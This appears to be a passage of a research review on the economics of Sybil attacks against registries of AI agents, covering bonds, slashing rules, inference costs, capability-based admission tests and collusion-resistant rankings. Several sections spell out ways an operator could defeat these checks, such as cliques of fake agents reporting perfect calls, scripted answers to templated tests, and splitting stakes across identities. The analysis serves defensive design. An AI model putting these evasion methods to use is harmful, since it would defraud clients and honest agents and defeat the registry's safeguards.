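### When a better reputation raises temptation

An agent with a better reputation has more to lose by cheating, but it also has more to steal, and Gatta and colleagues show that the extra gain can outweigh the extra loss.

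The comparison is easiest when reputation changes very slowly, so that an honest agent keeps its current volume and a thief who starts again stays near the bottom. Without a stake, theft brings in θ once per dollar of volume, while honest service brings in f every period, which is worth f/(1 − β) today. With the baseline values and β = 0.9, a dollar of volume is worth 70 cents to a thief and 60 cents to an honest agent, so each extra dollar of business adds 10 cents to the temptation to steal. Above a β of about 0.914, honest service is worth more than theft, and a better reputation makes the agent more reliable. At β = 0.95, for example, the honest fees are worth $1.20.

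The formulas for this slow case also give the share of states (combinations of level and maturity) in which theft pays. The table uses the baseline values and a = 0.02.

| β | Value of all honest fees per $1 of volume | States where theft pays without a stake | Stake at which theft pays in no state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0.12 | 96 percent | 55 percent of volume |
| 0.8 | $0.30 | 93 percent | 39 percent of volume |
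| 0.9 | $0.60 | 48 percent | 7 percent of volume |
| 0.95 | $1.20 | none | none needed |

A patient agent therefore needs a far smaller stake than the 60 percent from the one-period test, but an agent whose operator plans to shut it down next month needs almost the full 60 percent. Gatta and colleagues link β to how often clients arrive, so a busy agent would count as patient, but a registry can't observe its operator's plans.

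The shares give every combination of level and maturity equal weight, although agents may cluster in a few. At β = 0.9, theft is profitable only for agents with more than about 45 percent of the maximum volume, the ones clients trust most. The slow case also exaggerates the punishment, because real agents can rebuild a record. If top ratings are as cheap and effective as Xiong and colleagues found, a whitewashed agent could restore its level almost at once, though its maturity would take time. When both recover faster, a thief loses less by starting again, so the stake has to supply more of the deterrent.

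### Stakes that cost more to hold than to lose

A thief forfeits each dollar of stake once, while an honest agent pays a cost of a in every period to hold it, with a present value of a/(1 − β). If a is greater than 1 − β, holding a dollar of stake forever costs more than forfeiting it. With a = 0.02, this happens when β is above 0.98. In that case, a larger stake increases the temptation to steal for an agent with enough business.

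Under the assumptions of Gatta and colleagues, however, this never makes an honest agent steal. They require a to be smaller than f, so if a is also greater than 1 − β, then f/(1 − β) is greater than one, and the future fees on a dollar of volume are worth more than the dollar. Theft would then leave any agent with much business worse off, and a larger stake only slightly reduces that loss. In the slow case, they prove that raising the stake never adds to the states in which theft pays.

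Gatta and colleagues leave open what happens when the stake costs more to hold than the agent earns in fees, though they warn that a very large stake could be counterproductive in this over-staking regime. Suppose an agent earns 1 percent on its volume and has to stake 60 percent of it, still with a = 0.02. For each dollar of volume, the agent earns 1 cent in fees but pays 1.2 cents to hold the stake, so honest work loses money. Thin margins are plausible for an agent that forwards large sums for a small commission, so a registry for payment agents could run into this problem before a registry for translators does.

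Stakes can also make honest agents do worse work. In the model, an honest agent never spends more on quality when the required stake rises and may spend less, because each extra dollar of business requires more locked money and is therefore less profitable.

Gatta and colleagues suggest paying a return on the stake to reduce both effects. But if that return makes up for the forgone interest, someone with thousands of fake identities can hold a bond for each at almost no cost, as long as the registry never slashes them.

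### Operators with several identities

Gatta and colleagues model identities used one after another, so their thresholds do not directly cover an operator who runs a thousand agents at once. They mention Sybil identities as a motivation for their work and a natural extension of it.

A stake proportional to volume adds no cost for extra identities. Ten agents that handle $100 each need the same total stake as one agent that handles $1,000, and 10,000 fake listings with no clients need no stake. A flat bond charges for each listing, but it deters theft less as an agent's business grows. To deter both theft and crowding, a registry would need a flat bond for every identity plus a stake that grows with volume.

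Having several identities also softens the punishment for theft. An operator can build up five good records, steal through one and continue with the other four. An operator without a spare could buy an identity with its record. Either way, the thief doesn't start again from 0.01, so the stake has to make up for the reputation the thief no longer loses.

Chitra and colleagues study a similar problem in restaking, where Ethereum validators take the deposit that secures the blockchain and pledge it to other services too, such as bridges between chains. Each service pays them extra and can slash the deposit. An attack on a service succeeds if the attackers control a large enough share of the stake pledged to it.

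Suppose an attack requires 100 ether of stake and the attacker has 200. Under a single identity, all 200 are at risk, but an attacker who splits the stake equally between two identities and attacks with only one risks just 100. Chitra and colleagues call this a Type I attack, in which only one of the attacker's identities takes part. In a Type II attack, more than one takes part, and the attacker hopes the total penalty will be lower than for a single large identity.

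One slashing rule in the paper calculates how much more stake the attackers had than they needed and deducts this surplus from each attacker's penalty. Attackers then have no reason to make a Type I attack, because the rule already spares the surplus. But each identity gets the deduction, so an attacker can reduce the total penalty by splitting into several identities. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker with a stake of 1.5 loses 1.33 as a single identity but only about 1.0 after splitting into three.

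Another rule takes the same percentage from every attacker, so splitting a stake among several attacking identities changes nothing. If the attackers divide the loot in proportion to their stakes, this rule also prevents Type I attacks on a single service. With two services of different sizes, holding back part of the stake can again be profitable.

The impossibility result of Chitra and colleagues covers every rule with three properties:

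- Splitting a stake among identities that behave identically doesn't change the total penalty.
- The penalty brings the attackers' remaining stake down to a level at which the attack would no longer succeed.
- Nobody loses more than their own stake, or gains from the penalty.

They argue that no such rule removes the incentive for both types of attack in all circumstances. To rule out Type II attacks, the penalty must depend on the total stake, not the number of identities. But as an attacker commits more stake, its share of the loot grows ever more slowly. If the penalty keeps rising in proportion to stake, beyond some point the attacker profits more by committing less.

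The written proof requires a large profit from the second service, which is a weakness because a larger profit makes holding back less attractive in its formula. The argument does work for moderate profits. Suppose two services are worth 1 each, the other attackers have committed 1 to each, and the penalty is 80 percent. An attacker who pledges a stake of 1 to both services gets half of each, loses 0.8 and nets 0.2. With a stake of 0.58, it nets 0.27, provided the attack still succeeds. This calculation, like the proof, holds the penalty rate fixed, whereas the equal-percentage rule raises the rate when an attacker withdraws. The result is therefore most convincing for rules with a fixed rate, such as confiscating the entire stake.

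A registry has the same gap. If an operator steals through one of their eighteen bonded translation agents, the contract can slash that agent's $100 bond. The other seventeen have broken no rule, and nothing on the ledger connects them to the thief. To take all eighteen bonds, somebody would have to prove that the agents have the same owner.

### Proving a breach

The model of Gatta and colleagues assumes that every thief loses its stake. If slashing follows only a fraction p of thefts, the denominator of the threshold changes from 1 − a to p − a. If p is one half, the baseline agent would have to stake 123 percent of its volume. Once p falls below about 86 percent, the required stake exceeds the 70 percent that a thief can take, which is the most that the model allows. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on how reliably someone can prove theft.

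In a footnote, Friedman and Resnick consider a bond for each new name, which the owner forfeits if a central authority finds misconduct. They see the need for this authority as the main disadvantage of bonds, so they prefer a plain entry fee, which needs no authority. A smart contract can replace the authority only if it can check the evidence itself.

Some faults are provable, such as an Ethereum validator's contradictory votes. A rerun or a cryptographic proof can also show that a computation was wrong, if the program and its input are fixed. A contract can also detect that an agent posted nothing to the ledger by a deadline.

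Much of what AI agents sell doesn't fit this pattern. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a second run may produce a different translation that is just as good. If the agent commits in advance to a model, its settings and the random numbers, a validator can check whether it ran that model, which would expose an agent that charged for an expensive model and used a cheap one. But a correct run can still produce a bad translation, and deciding whether it is bad takes judgement. A contract also can't verify that a file delivered on time is a translation at all.

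A dishonest review is even harder to detect. A client who gives 95 points to a poor translation may be lying, careless or easily pleased, and the contract records the same signed number in each case. Proof of payment shows that money moved, but an operator can pay its own agent from another address and get the money back. A registry could slash reviewers whose scores are far from the average. But if most of the reviewers are fake, this rule punishes the honest ones.

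Identities that share an operator usually leave no proof of it either, since they need not contradict one another. Running several identities isn't necessarily wrong, as the developer with one agent on three chains shows. A registry could make hiding the connection an offence, but it would have to rely on circumstantial evidence, such as bonds that came from the same address, agents that answer from the same server, or reviews that arrive within seconds of each other. A careful operator can avoid all of these, and honest strangers who use the same exchange and hosting company may look like one person.

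Such mistakes are expensive for honest operators. If a monthly check wrongly confiscated 1 percent of honest bonds, an honest operator with a $100 bond would lose an average of $1 a month, more than twice the 41 cents of interest the money could have earned at 5 percent a year.

Someone therefore has to weigh the evidence. If anyone can join the panel of judges, an operator can fill it with Sybil identities, the same risk as in AgentBond's disputes. Limiting the panel to approved judges brings back a trusted authority. An authority that could reliably tell which agents share an operator could publish that information or refuse the extra listings without needing a bond.

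## Cost estimates: inference against stake

A registry that can't tell which agents share an operator has to rely on making identities expensive. At 5 percent interest, a $100 bond costs about 1.4 cents a day, which may be negligible compared with the cost of running a language model all day. But many fake identities need little or no inference.

### The break-even bond

If an identity needs d dollars of inference a day and money costs its owner r a year, a bond of B costs r·B/365 a day. The two costs are equal when

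B = 365·d / r

If running an agent costs $1 a day and locking up money costs 5 percent a year, the operator spends more on running the agent than on locking up any bond below $7,300. Locking up a $100 bond would account for only 1.4 percent of the combined cost, so doubling the bond would change that cost little.

The length of stay does not affect the break-even bond, since both costs build up daily. The break-even bond does depend heavily on the cost of capital. It is $18,250 for an operator whose idle cash would earn 2 percent and $1,825 for one who borrows at 20 percent. The formula assumes that the registry returns the whole bond.

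A bond of the break-even size may not deter anyone. A fake agent that brings in $5 a day is still profitable if inference costs $1 a day and holding a $7,300 bond costs another $1 a day.

### What one task costs

Model providers charge by the token, a piece of text about four characters long in English, and output tokens cost more than input tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* calculates the cost of a one-hour coding session with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. A translation agent might need about as many to translate a 10,000-word contract and check the result, so the estimates below assume these token counts per task.

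Anthropic charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for Claude Haiku 5.5, its cheapest model, for prompts under 100,000 tokens. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6 Luna. At these prices, the task costs 0.5 cents for input and 0.75 cents for output, or 1.25 cents in total. Claude Fable 5.2, a frontier model, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the same prices, according to ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026). The task costs $1 with either of these models.

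An operator can also download an open-weight model and run it on its own machine. *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (Laurie and Clayton, 2004) estimated the daily cost of a spammer's computer by spreading its price over 1,000 days and adding electricity and an internet connection. Suppose the operator's machine costs $3,000, uses $1 of electricity a day and writes 100 tokens a second. With its price also spread over 1,000 days, it costs $4 a day whether it is busy or idle. If it writes continuously, it can finish 576 tasks a day at 0.69 cents each.

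| Model | Cost per task | Break-even bond at one task a day | Break-even bond at ten tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 cents | $91 | $913 |
| Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $1.00 | $7,300 | $73,000 |
| Own machine, one identity | $4.00 at one a day, $0.40 at ten | $29,200 | $29,200 |
| Own machine, fully used by many identities | 0.69 cents | $51 | $507 |

For an agent that does one task a day on a cheap model, inference costs about as much as the interest on a $100 bond. On a frontier model, it costs about 73 times as much. An operator who owns the machine pays the most per agent when running one agent and the least when running several hundred, which favours an operator with many identities over a newcomer with one.

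Token counts vary widely between tasks. Oz explains in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs* that an agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so the bill grows with the square of the session's length. An agent that needs twice as many steps can therefore use almost four times as many input tokens.

Companies also host open-weight models and charge by the token. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models on the marketplace OpenRouter, found that closed models cost a median of 5.6 times as much as open-weight ones. It did not match the models for quality. Haiku and Luna are also already so cheap that an attacker might save much less by switching from them to an open-weight model.

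### Listings that never run a model

An operator who wants to fill eighteen of the first twenty places on a list needs a name, a description and an address for each agent. The operator doesn't have to run a model until a buyer sends a request, and even then can avoid it by having one server reply that each agent is busy.

An operator who only wants buyers to see fake names and give up on finding an honest rival doesn't need to run any inference. The price of frontier models is then irrelevant and the break-even bond is zero, so any bond costs more than running the agents. ERC-8004 accepts entries with no live service, and only measurement can show what share of registered agents have one.

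### Reviews by the hundred

Under ERC-8004, a fake reviewer only has to submit a score, but a written review may look more convincing. The operator can ask for a hundred reviews in one request, with different tones, lengths and complaints, then post each from a different identity. If each review takes 80 tokens and the instructions take 500, the request costs 0.4 cents on Haiku.

Ten thousand reviews cost about 41 cents this way, the same as 30 days' interest on one $100 bond. Anthropic halves its prices for work that can wait, which lowers the total to about 20 cents. The same reviews would cost $32 on Fable at full price. Gas costs far more than writing the reviews. Even on BNB Chain, Xiong and colleagues measured a gas cost of 0.42 cents per rating, about a hundred times the cost of writing one review with Haiku.

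For an identity that posts one review a month, the break-even bond, which costs as much to hold as the review costs to write, is about one cent. Holding a $100 bond for one day costs 340 times as much as writing the review. That may still be too little to deter the operator, but inference adds almost nothing to the total cost.

### Agents that deliver

Inference becomes a real expense when buyers try out the fake translation agents and expect translations. Most of this expense comes from the work and would be the same with fewer identities. If buyers order 36 translations a day, the operator pays for 36 tasks whether the orders are spread across the eighteen agents or all go to one. Using eighteen identities instead of one does, however, multiply the bonds by eighteen.

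The break-even formula should therefore count only the inference that each additional identity requires. This includes free samples that each agent gives to every buyer comparing agents, and tests that every identity has to pass. It excludes free samples limited to one per new client, because the operator gives away the same number however many agents it has.

The operator can also do the work more cheaply than eighteen strangers could. With prompt caching, a provider stores the processed beginning of a prompt and charges less for later requests that start with the same text. On Haiku, Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for stored text. If all eighteen agents use the same 40,000 tokens of instructions and glossary, a task costs 0.89 cents instead of 1.25. On Fable, where the discount is larger, it costs 69 cents instead of $1.

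Storing the text costs 25 percent extra the first time, and the cheapest storage lasts five minutes. The operator of eighteen busy agents can reuse the stored text across clients. An independent translator with one job a day can reuse it between the steps of that job, but has to pay to store it again the next day. In Kwon and colleagues' terms, the Sybil cost here is negative, since one operator posing as many pays less than the same number of real operators would pay in total.

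### Admission by capability test

A registry can require inference from each identity by making every agent answer new questions to join, and perhaps to stay. In *Fortytwo*, Larin, Naumenko and colleagues (2025) propose such a test for a network whose members each run a language model. When a client sends a request, the members answer it and then compare one another's answers in pairs. The network returns the highest-ranked answer, giving more weight to rankings by members with a good record.

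An operator with many members could rank its own answers first. *Self-Supervised Inference of Agents in Trustless Environments* (Larin, Nikitin and Firsov, 2024) describes the group's previous design, in which each member had to buy a ticket with tokens. The 2025 design requires computation instead, because the developers think requiring payment favours the rich.

A newcomer chooses the subjects it claims to know, such as mathematics or programming. The network generates questions from templates, randomly changing the numbers, wording or setting so that nobody can memorise the answers. Each correct answer counts in proportion to the computation it takes, and the newcomer may join paid rounds once its total reaches a threshold. Members that do nothing gradually lose their reputation. If a member's reputation falls below a minimum, the network sets it to zero and the member must retake the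 whole test. An operator therefore can't keep a thousand members in good standing without running a model for them.

Larin and colleagues don't say how many questions there are. Suppose there are a hundred, and each takes 1,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens. An identity then costs 21 cents to admit with Haiku, if Haiku can pass, or $16.80 with Fable. A thousand identities cost $210 with Haiku or $16,800 with Fable.

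An applicant who buys inference to pass an entry test can't get the money back, and it goes to a model provider instead of the registry's owner, so the test works like a burned registration fee. An attacker who owns the hardware pays less, and one with spare capacity pays for little more than electricity.

Every answer uses up inference, so if the network keeps testing, the operator's cost grows with both the number of identities and the time they stay, as it does for Maleki and colleagues' throughput-bounded resources. But the operator can buy inference on demand and use it for whichever identity has a test that day. Testing every identity at once, as Douceur required, wouldn't help much, because the operator can send a thousand requests at the same time, subject to the provider's rate limits.

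Templates also make repeated tests cheaper to pass. An operator with a thousand identities sees each template many times, so it could pay once for a strong model to write a short program that solves every version of a problem, then use that program for its remaining identities.

### Fortytwo's attack results

Passing the test shows that someone behind the identity can run a capable model, but not that each identity has a different person behind it. For their experiments, Larin and colleagues built a 35-member swarm from copies of three open-weight models, and an attacker could do the same.

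In tests, the network remained usable, with accuracy above 70 percent, when up to 30 percent of members submitted random or hostile rankings. In a swarm of 35, that is about ten members. At the prices above, ten identities would cost between $2.10 and $168 to admit. The tests measured how much damage a given share of bad members does, but not how hard it is to reach that share.

To catch members who work together, the network tracks how often each one ranks another in the top half. In a swarm of 35, this happens by chance about 51 percent of the time, and penalties start at 1.2 times that rate, or 62 percent. With the penalty strength λ set to 10, a pair whose members always rank each other in the top half keeps 2 percent of its weight, but a pair whose members do so 60 percent of the time loses nothing. An operator with many members could therefore give each of them a modest advantage without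 triggering the penalty.

Larin and colleagues report that in their simulations an attacker could never profit from more than one identity if λ was above 10 and entry cost far more than operation. They state this in one sentence and show no data. Their formula for the attacker's revenue also leaves out the 62 percent threshold. Under that formula, two identities that rank each other highly only as often as chance predicts would keep 0.6 percent of their rewards. The network has no way to identify the attacker's members, so it would have to apply the same penalty to honest pairs. If the simulations used this formula, they greatly overstate the protection.

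Requiring entry to cost far more than operation is a problem in itself. If a test question takes as much computation as a client's request, any newcomer, honest or not, that expects to handle 1,000 requests must first answer many thousands of questions.

### The lesson from email

In 1992, Dwork and Naor proposed that senders of email perform a computation for each message. They hoped that a few seconds of computing would hardly affect an ordinary sender but would stop anyone who sent millions of messages. Laurie and Clayton calculated how much computation the scheme would need.

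One analysis of spam put the cost of a spammer's machine at no more than $1 a day and assumed that the spammer wanted another $1 in profit. Advertisers had once paid 0.1 cents per message and might do so again, and at that rate 2,000 messages a day would earn the $2. Keeping a machine below 2,000 messages a day would require more than 43.2 seconds of computing per message.

The average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, which would leave a margin of 33 to one if all machines were equally fast. But spammers would buy fast machines, while everyone else used what they had. Even with puzzles designed to narrow the difference, the fastest machines were four times as fast as the slowest, which reduced the margin to about eight to one.

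Laurie and Clayton then considered spammers who steal computing power. If spammers controlled a million hijacked machines, keeping spam to 1 percent of legitimate email would require 346 seconds of work per message. Each machine could then send 250 messages a day, only four times the legitimate average.

Many honest senders send far more email than average. Among about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, 1.56 percent sent more than four times the daily average, and 0.62 percent sent more than eight times. Hourly limits would have affected 5 to 13 percent of users, because many people switch on their computers just before they write. Laurie and Clayton concluded that a uniform charge couldn't stop spam without also stopping a significant number of legitimate senders.

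The same calculation gives a worse result for a registry. In the earlier example, eighteen fake listings earn $50 a month, or $2.78 each. On Haiku, each identity would have to run 222 unpaid test tasks a month to use up that profit. An honest agent that clears 30 cents a month can afford 24, so enough tests to stop the attack would cost it nine times what it earns. These earnings are invented, but a uniform charge fails in this way whenever a fake listing earns more than an honest newcomer.

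Adam Back, who invented the email scheme Hashcash, objected that the calculation ignored a milder variant in which senders do the proof of work only for their first message to a stranger. Laurie (2004) conceded in *Proof-of-work analysis* that this might change the numbers but said it would bring many complications. An entry test resembles this variant. Like an exit delay on a bond, it burdens throwaway identities much more than lasting ones, whether those are honest or fake.

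In *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, Gardner-Stephen suggested requiring proof of work only for messages that a filter has already flagged as suspicious. A registry could similarly test only suspicious agents, though it would need a way to recognise them. Neither change stops attackers who steal the computation. CircleID's *Another Try at Proof-of-Work e-Postage Email* argues that proof of work fails because attackers can use hijacked machines. Today's equivalent would be running models through someone else's account.

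### Whether useful work pays for itself

Most email puzzles produced nothing of value. If a registry required work that somebody wanted, honest agents might earn back what they spent on it. In *Proofs of Work and Bread Pudding Protocols*, Jakobsson and Juels (1999) named such schemes after a dish that uses up stale bread. The work done for the proof also produces a separate, useful result that others can verify. Larin and colleagues want to add test answers to datasets or give good ones to users for free. Once admitted, members maintain their reputation by doing paid work.

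It is hard to make a test both useful and easy to grade. A registry can instantly grade a mathematics problem if it already knows the answer, but then nobody needs the answer. A client might need a contract translated, but no answer key exists for that. Other agents could grade the translation, but they may belong to the same operator as the agent being tested.

Payment also helps attackers as much as honest agents. If a client pays 5 cents for a translation that costs 1.25 cents on Haiku, the operator makes 3.75 cents whether it runs one agent or eighteen. Work therefore deters an operator from adding identities only if it is unpaid, and honest newcomers have to do that unpaid work too.

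The reply works better when clients are scarce. If buyers order 200 translations a day, an operator with 1,000 fake agents can't find paid work for most of them. A registry could remove every agent that completes fewer than ten paid jobs a month. The operator could get around this by posing as a client and hiring its own agents, which would cost only gas and any fees. It wouldn't have to run the model, because no real client would see the translations. To prevent this, the registry has to assign the jobs itself, as Fortytwo does, or verify that clients are independent of the operator.

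Clients also have to be willing to pay the swarm's full price. Larin and colleagues estimate that a swarm of 35 agents uses about 40 times the computation of a single answer, 35 for the answers and five for the rankings. At Haiku's prices, that raises the cost of a task from 1.25 cents to 50 cents. Clients may sometimes accept this, since the swarm answered 85.9 percent of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, compared with 68.7 percent for a majority vote among the same models. For a routine translation, however, a client could pay just one agent. The extra computation would then be a security cost that the network has to fund some other way.

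### Fixed tests and falling prices

A test that costs enough to deter fake identities today may soon cost very little. On OpenAI's *Pricing* page in September 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, so the standard task cost 2.8 cents. Within days, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Luna, which does the same task for 1.25 cents. In *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic announced a cut in frontier-model prices from $10 to $8 per million input tokens and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens, which lowered the cost of the task from $1.25 to $1.

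The drop is much larger over a longer period. OpenAI's September price list still included the June 2023 version of GPT-4, at $30 and $60 per million tokens. The standard task costs $2.40 on that model, 192 times as much as on GPT-6 Luna. If Luna can pass any test that GPT-4 could, the cost of passing has halved about every five months. Newer models may also need fewer tokens for the same work, as OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports for demanding tasks.

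A fixed test requires a fixed level of ability, and the price of that ability falls as cheap models improve. An analysis by The Stochastic Parrot seems to conflict with the figures above, since it found almost no trend in the prices of newly released models between May 2023 and November 2026. But it tracked those prices regardless of what the models could do.

A registry can make up for this by setting more tasks. Keeping the cost of entry at $1 would have taken 36 standard tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna and would take 80 with GPT-6 Luna. The registry could instead set tasks that only a frontier model can do, which currently cost about $1 each. But that would exclude an honest translator who uses Haiku because it translates well enough at an eightieth of the price.

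## Simulations and prototypes: deposits, rankings and trust networks

A simulation can vary the price of an identity and show when an attack stops being profitable, but its designers must first assume how an attacker earns money. The results of the simulations and prototypes below depend heavily on that assumption.

### A ticket worth 1 percent of the prize

In the original 2024 design of the Fortytwo network by Larin and colleagues, members had to buy a ticket to answer a client's request. Each member ranks about a third of the other answers, and the winner takes most of the reward. The simulation set the reward at 20 tokens and varied the network from 10 to 500 members and the ticket from 0 to 2 tokens. Larin and colleagues concluded that a ticket costing 1 percent of the reward, or 0.2 tokens, makes a Sybil attack unprofitable even in a moderately sized network.

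Losers forfeit at least some of their ticket money, because the winner's reward includes part of the ticket value of members with poorer answers. The tickets are therefore not simply returnable bonds, even though the paper also calls them "token deposits". The result depends on this forfeiture. If everyone got the ticket back after an hour, locking up 0.2 tokens at 5 percent a year would cost about a millionth of a token, and almost any chance at the prize would be worth more.

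The paper gives no profit formula and doesn't say how many members the attacker controls, but a simple reconstruction fits its conclusion. Suppose all N members are equally likely to win, the winner gets its own ticket back, and the losers' tickets are burned. Each identity then breaks even when a ticket costs 20/(N − 1) tokens. That price is 0.2 tokens with 101 members, about 2.2 with 10, and about 0.04 with 500.

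In this reconstruction, the ticket price that removes the attacker's profit also leaves an honest member of average skill breaking even, before paying for inference. Only members whose answers are better than average still profit.

Giving the losers' tickets to the winner weakens the deterrent. If the winner collected all of them, an operator with a tenth of the identities would win a tenth of the time and, on average, recover everything it had spent on tickets, whatever their price. If the winner collected half, the break-even ticket price with 101 members would double to 0.4 tokens.

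Assuming equal chances is also generous, because an operator can rank its own answers first. Suppose 100 honest members face an operator whose 101 identities always vote together and win every round. The operator loses 100 tickets, worth 20 tokens, and wins the 20-token reward, so it breaks even. If it also collects half the value of all 200 losing tickets, it makes 20 tokens a round.

### When extra identities stop being useful

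The reconstruction treats every identity as equally valuable. *Manipulating Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2009) studies a network in which each additional identity is worth less than the one before. Members earn a dollar of internal currency for each job they do and spend it on jobs done by others. An operator with several identities gets picked for work more often, so it runs out of money less often.

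Suppose an agent stops volunteering once it has k dollars, and let r be its chance of earning a dollar divided by its chance of needing one. Over time, it can pay for a share (r − r^(k+1))/(1 − r^(k+1)) of its requests, or k/(k + 1) if r is 1. With one identity, an agent with r = 0.5 and k = 10 can pay for half of its requests. A second identity doubles r and raises the share to 91 percent, a third raises it to 99.4 percent, and a fourth adds about half a percentage point. A modest charge per identity would stop most users after the second or third.

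Kash and colleagues also found that once many members use Sybil identities, members without them get little work and have more reason to create some. They therefore advise designers to discourage the practice before it spreads.

The gains level off because the currency buys only services inside the network, whereas the operator of fake translation agents earns money it can spend anywhere. When fakes crowd a list, each one added may even gain the operator more than the last. Three fakes among the first twenty listings hardly bother a buyer, but the last few needed to fill those listings push the remaining rivals out of sight. A small charge that suits a network of people trading favours may therefore not suit a registry.

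### How AgentCity sets its stakes

The registration stake in *AgentCity*, a tenth of the mission's value, is a rule of thumb. Agents also lock a stake for each task within the mission, and this one has a derivation. Cheating doesn't pay if

s × p × z > G

where s is the stake, p the probability of detection, z the share of the stake that the contract slashes, and G the gain from cheating. With p = 0.805 and z = 0.33, the stake has to exceed 3.76 times the gain. For an agent that could capture the whole value of a $100,000 mission, that is about $376,000. Most of the multiple comes from slashing only a third of the stake. If the contract took all of it, $124,000 would be enough.

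The inequality assumes that a cheating agent keeps its gain even when caught. This is true of an agent that sells a client's confidential document, but not of one that hands in bad work, because AgentCity checks the work before paying for it. If detection also cancels the gain, the stake needs to exceed only 73 percent of what the agent would have gained.

The figure of 0.805 is the average chance that a panel of three agents detects a subtle manipulation. The agents do the same task, and the contract accepts a result on which two agree. *AgentCity* assumes that each honest agent has an even chance of noticing the manipulation. The chance that at least one notices is 87.5 percent with three honest agents and 75 percent with two. With one or none, the chance of detection is zero because colluders hold the majority. The average assumes that each agent independently has a 12 percent chance of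 being dishonest.

That average is weighted mostly toward panels with no dishonest member. If the cheat sits on the panel, detection depends on the other two members being honest, which happens 77 percent of the time. The chance of detection is then 58 percent, and the stake has to be 5.2 times the gain.

Independence is the harder assumption to defend, since one operator can control several agents. Suppose an operator owns 30 percent of all agents, everyone else is honest, and the network picks panels at random. When one of the operator's agents is on a panel, there is a 51 percent chance that at least one of the other two members also belongs to the operator. Detection falls to 37 percent, and the stake must be more than eight times the gain. To reach 30 percent against 100 honest agents, the operator needs 43 identities. Their registration stakes come to $430,000 on a $100,000 mission,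 but locking that money for a day costs only $59 at 5 percent a year.

The 12 percent is an assumption too. *AgentCity* assumes that 90 percent of agents would be dishonest if registration were free, and that a stake of 1,000 units would reduce this to 12 percent. In the prototype, 1,000 units are worth $2.50, so the calculation assumes that a very small stake is a strong deterrent. If $2.50 deterred no one, detection would be about 2 percent, and the task stake would have to exceed 140 times the gain.

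None of these figures comes from an experiment. In April 2026, *AgentCity* reported only pilot runs with five agents and mock contracts, and its main runs with 200 agents were still in progress. The paper calculates that the prototype's smallest task stake deters cheating only when the gain is below about 10 cents.

### Locked money against inference in AgentCity

The amounts look less forbidding once the stake comes back. For a one-day mission worth $100,000, at 5 percent a year:

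| | Money locked | Cost of locking it for a day |
|---|---|---|
| One registration | $10,000 | $1.37 |
| Ten registrations | $100,000 | $13.70 |
| One task stake at the highest risk level | $376,259 | $51.54 |

*AgentCity* puts inference at 10 cents to $1 per task. Holding the task stake for a day therefore costs 50 to 500 times as much as running the agent. With a frontier model and a $100 bond, running the agent is the larger cost. The stake has to match what an agent could steal, which has little to do with what the agent costs to run.

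Honest agents also bear this cost, which *AgentCity* calculates at $103 a day, assuming a 10 percent cost of capital. It concedes that only operators with cheap or idle money could afford the riskiest tasks, which might concentrate work among rich incumbents, and suggests letting small operators pool their stakes.

It also recommends panels of five for valuable missions. Under the same assumptions, detection rises to 0.934 and the stake per agent falls to about $324,000. But five agents have to lock money instead of three, so the total stake rises from $1.13 million to $1.62 million. The task also has to be run two more times.

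### Ranking by usage and competence

Money isn't the only way to limit what a fake identity can do. A registry could let anyone in but give unproven agents a low rank. Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose a ranking called AgentRank-UC that adapts PageRank, Google's original method of ranking web pages by the links between them. Agents report how often they called one another and how the calls went. The usage score of agent j is

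x_j = α × (sum over all callers i of P_ij × x_i) + (1 − α) × v_j

where P_ij is the share of i's calls that went to j. Calls from highly ranked agents therefore count for more. The baseline v_j is a share that every agent gets without any calls, so that newcomers stay visible. The competence score y_j works the same way, but it weights calls by their reported success, quality, speed, cost and safety. The final score is proportional to x_j^p × y_j^(1−p), with p between 0 and 1.

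Multiplying the scores penalises agents that do well on only one. If colluders push an agent's usage score to 9 percent of the total while its competence score is 0.1 percent, its combined value with p = 0.5 is 0.95 percent. This is just below the value for an honest agent with 1 percent on both. The colluders' agent would score nine times as high as the honest one if only usage counted.

Krishanamachari and Rajesh tested the ranking in a simulation with several types of agent, sudden shocks and adversarial behaviour. They report that the combined ranking did better than ranking by usage or competence alone, adapted quickly when agents' performance changed and resisted Sybil-style manipulation. They also prove that a clique's share of the total usage score can't exceed α + (1 − α)·v_S, where v_S is its combined baseline. This limit is loose, because with α = 0.85, a common choice for PageRank,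 a clique with a baseline of 1 percent could in principle hold about 85 percent if everyone sent all their calls to it.

Under the formula, a clique whose members call only one another, and whom nobody else calls, keeps exactly its baseline share of the usage score. Its members can't raise that share by faking more calls, because each caller's calls count only as shares of that caller's total, but they can raise it by adding identities. If every agent gets an equal baseline, a clique of 10,000 fakes beside 1,000 honest agents holds 91 percent of the score.

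An operator can also concentrate that score on one agent. Suppose a registry has 1,000 honest agents, and 99 fakes send all their calls to one translator, which sends its own calls back to them. With α = 0.85, the translator's usage score is 46 times that of the average honest agent.

The competence score should expose this, but callers report whether a call succeeded. The 99 fakes can report 99 perfect translations without running a model, and the competence score rises by the same factor. The proof that the combined ranking resists a clique assumes that collusion leaves the competence scores unchanged, so it does not cover this attack.

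The proposal includes random audits of 1 to 5 percent of reported relationships each period. One check compares the caller's count with that of the agent it called, but the counts will agree when both agents belong to the same operator. Attested hardware and a search for tight clusters of agents that suddenly start calling one another would be harder to get around.

Staked or verified identities get a larger baseline, but Krishanamachari and Rajesh don't specify how it depends on the stake. If the baseline grew in proportion to the stake, an operator would gain nothing by splitting its money across identities, as in proof of stake. If every staked identity got the same bonus, the stake would in effect be a flat bond. New identities also start with little influence and gain it over several periods, but staking lets them skip some of the wait, which may be its most useful benefit to an operator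 who wants throwaway identities.

### AgentValve: trust as a spending limit

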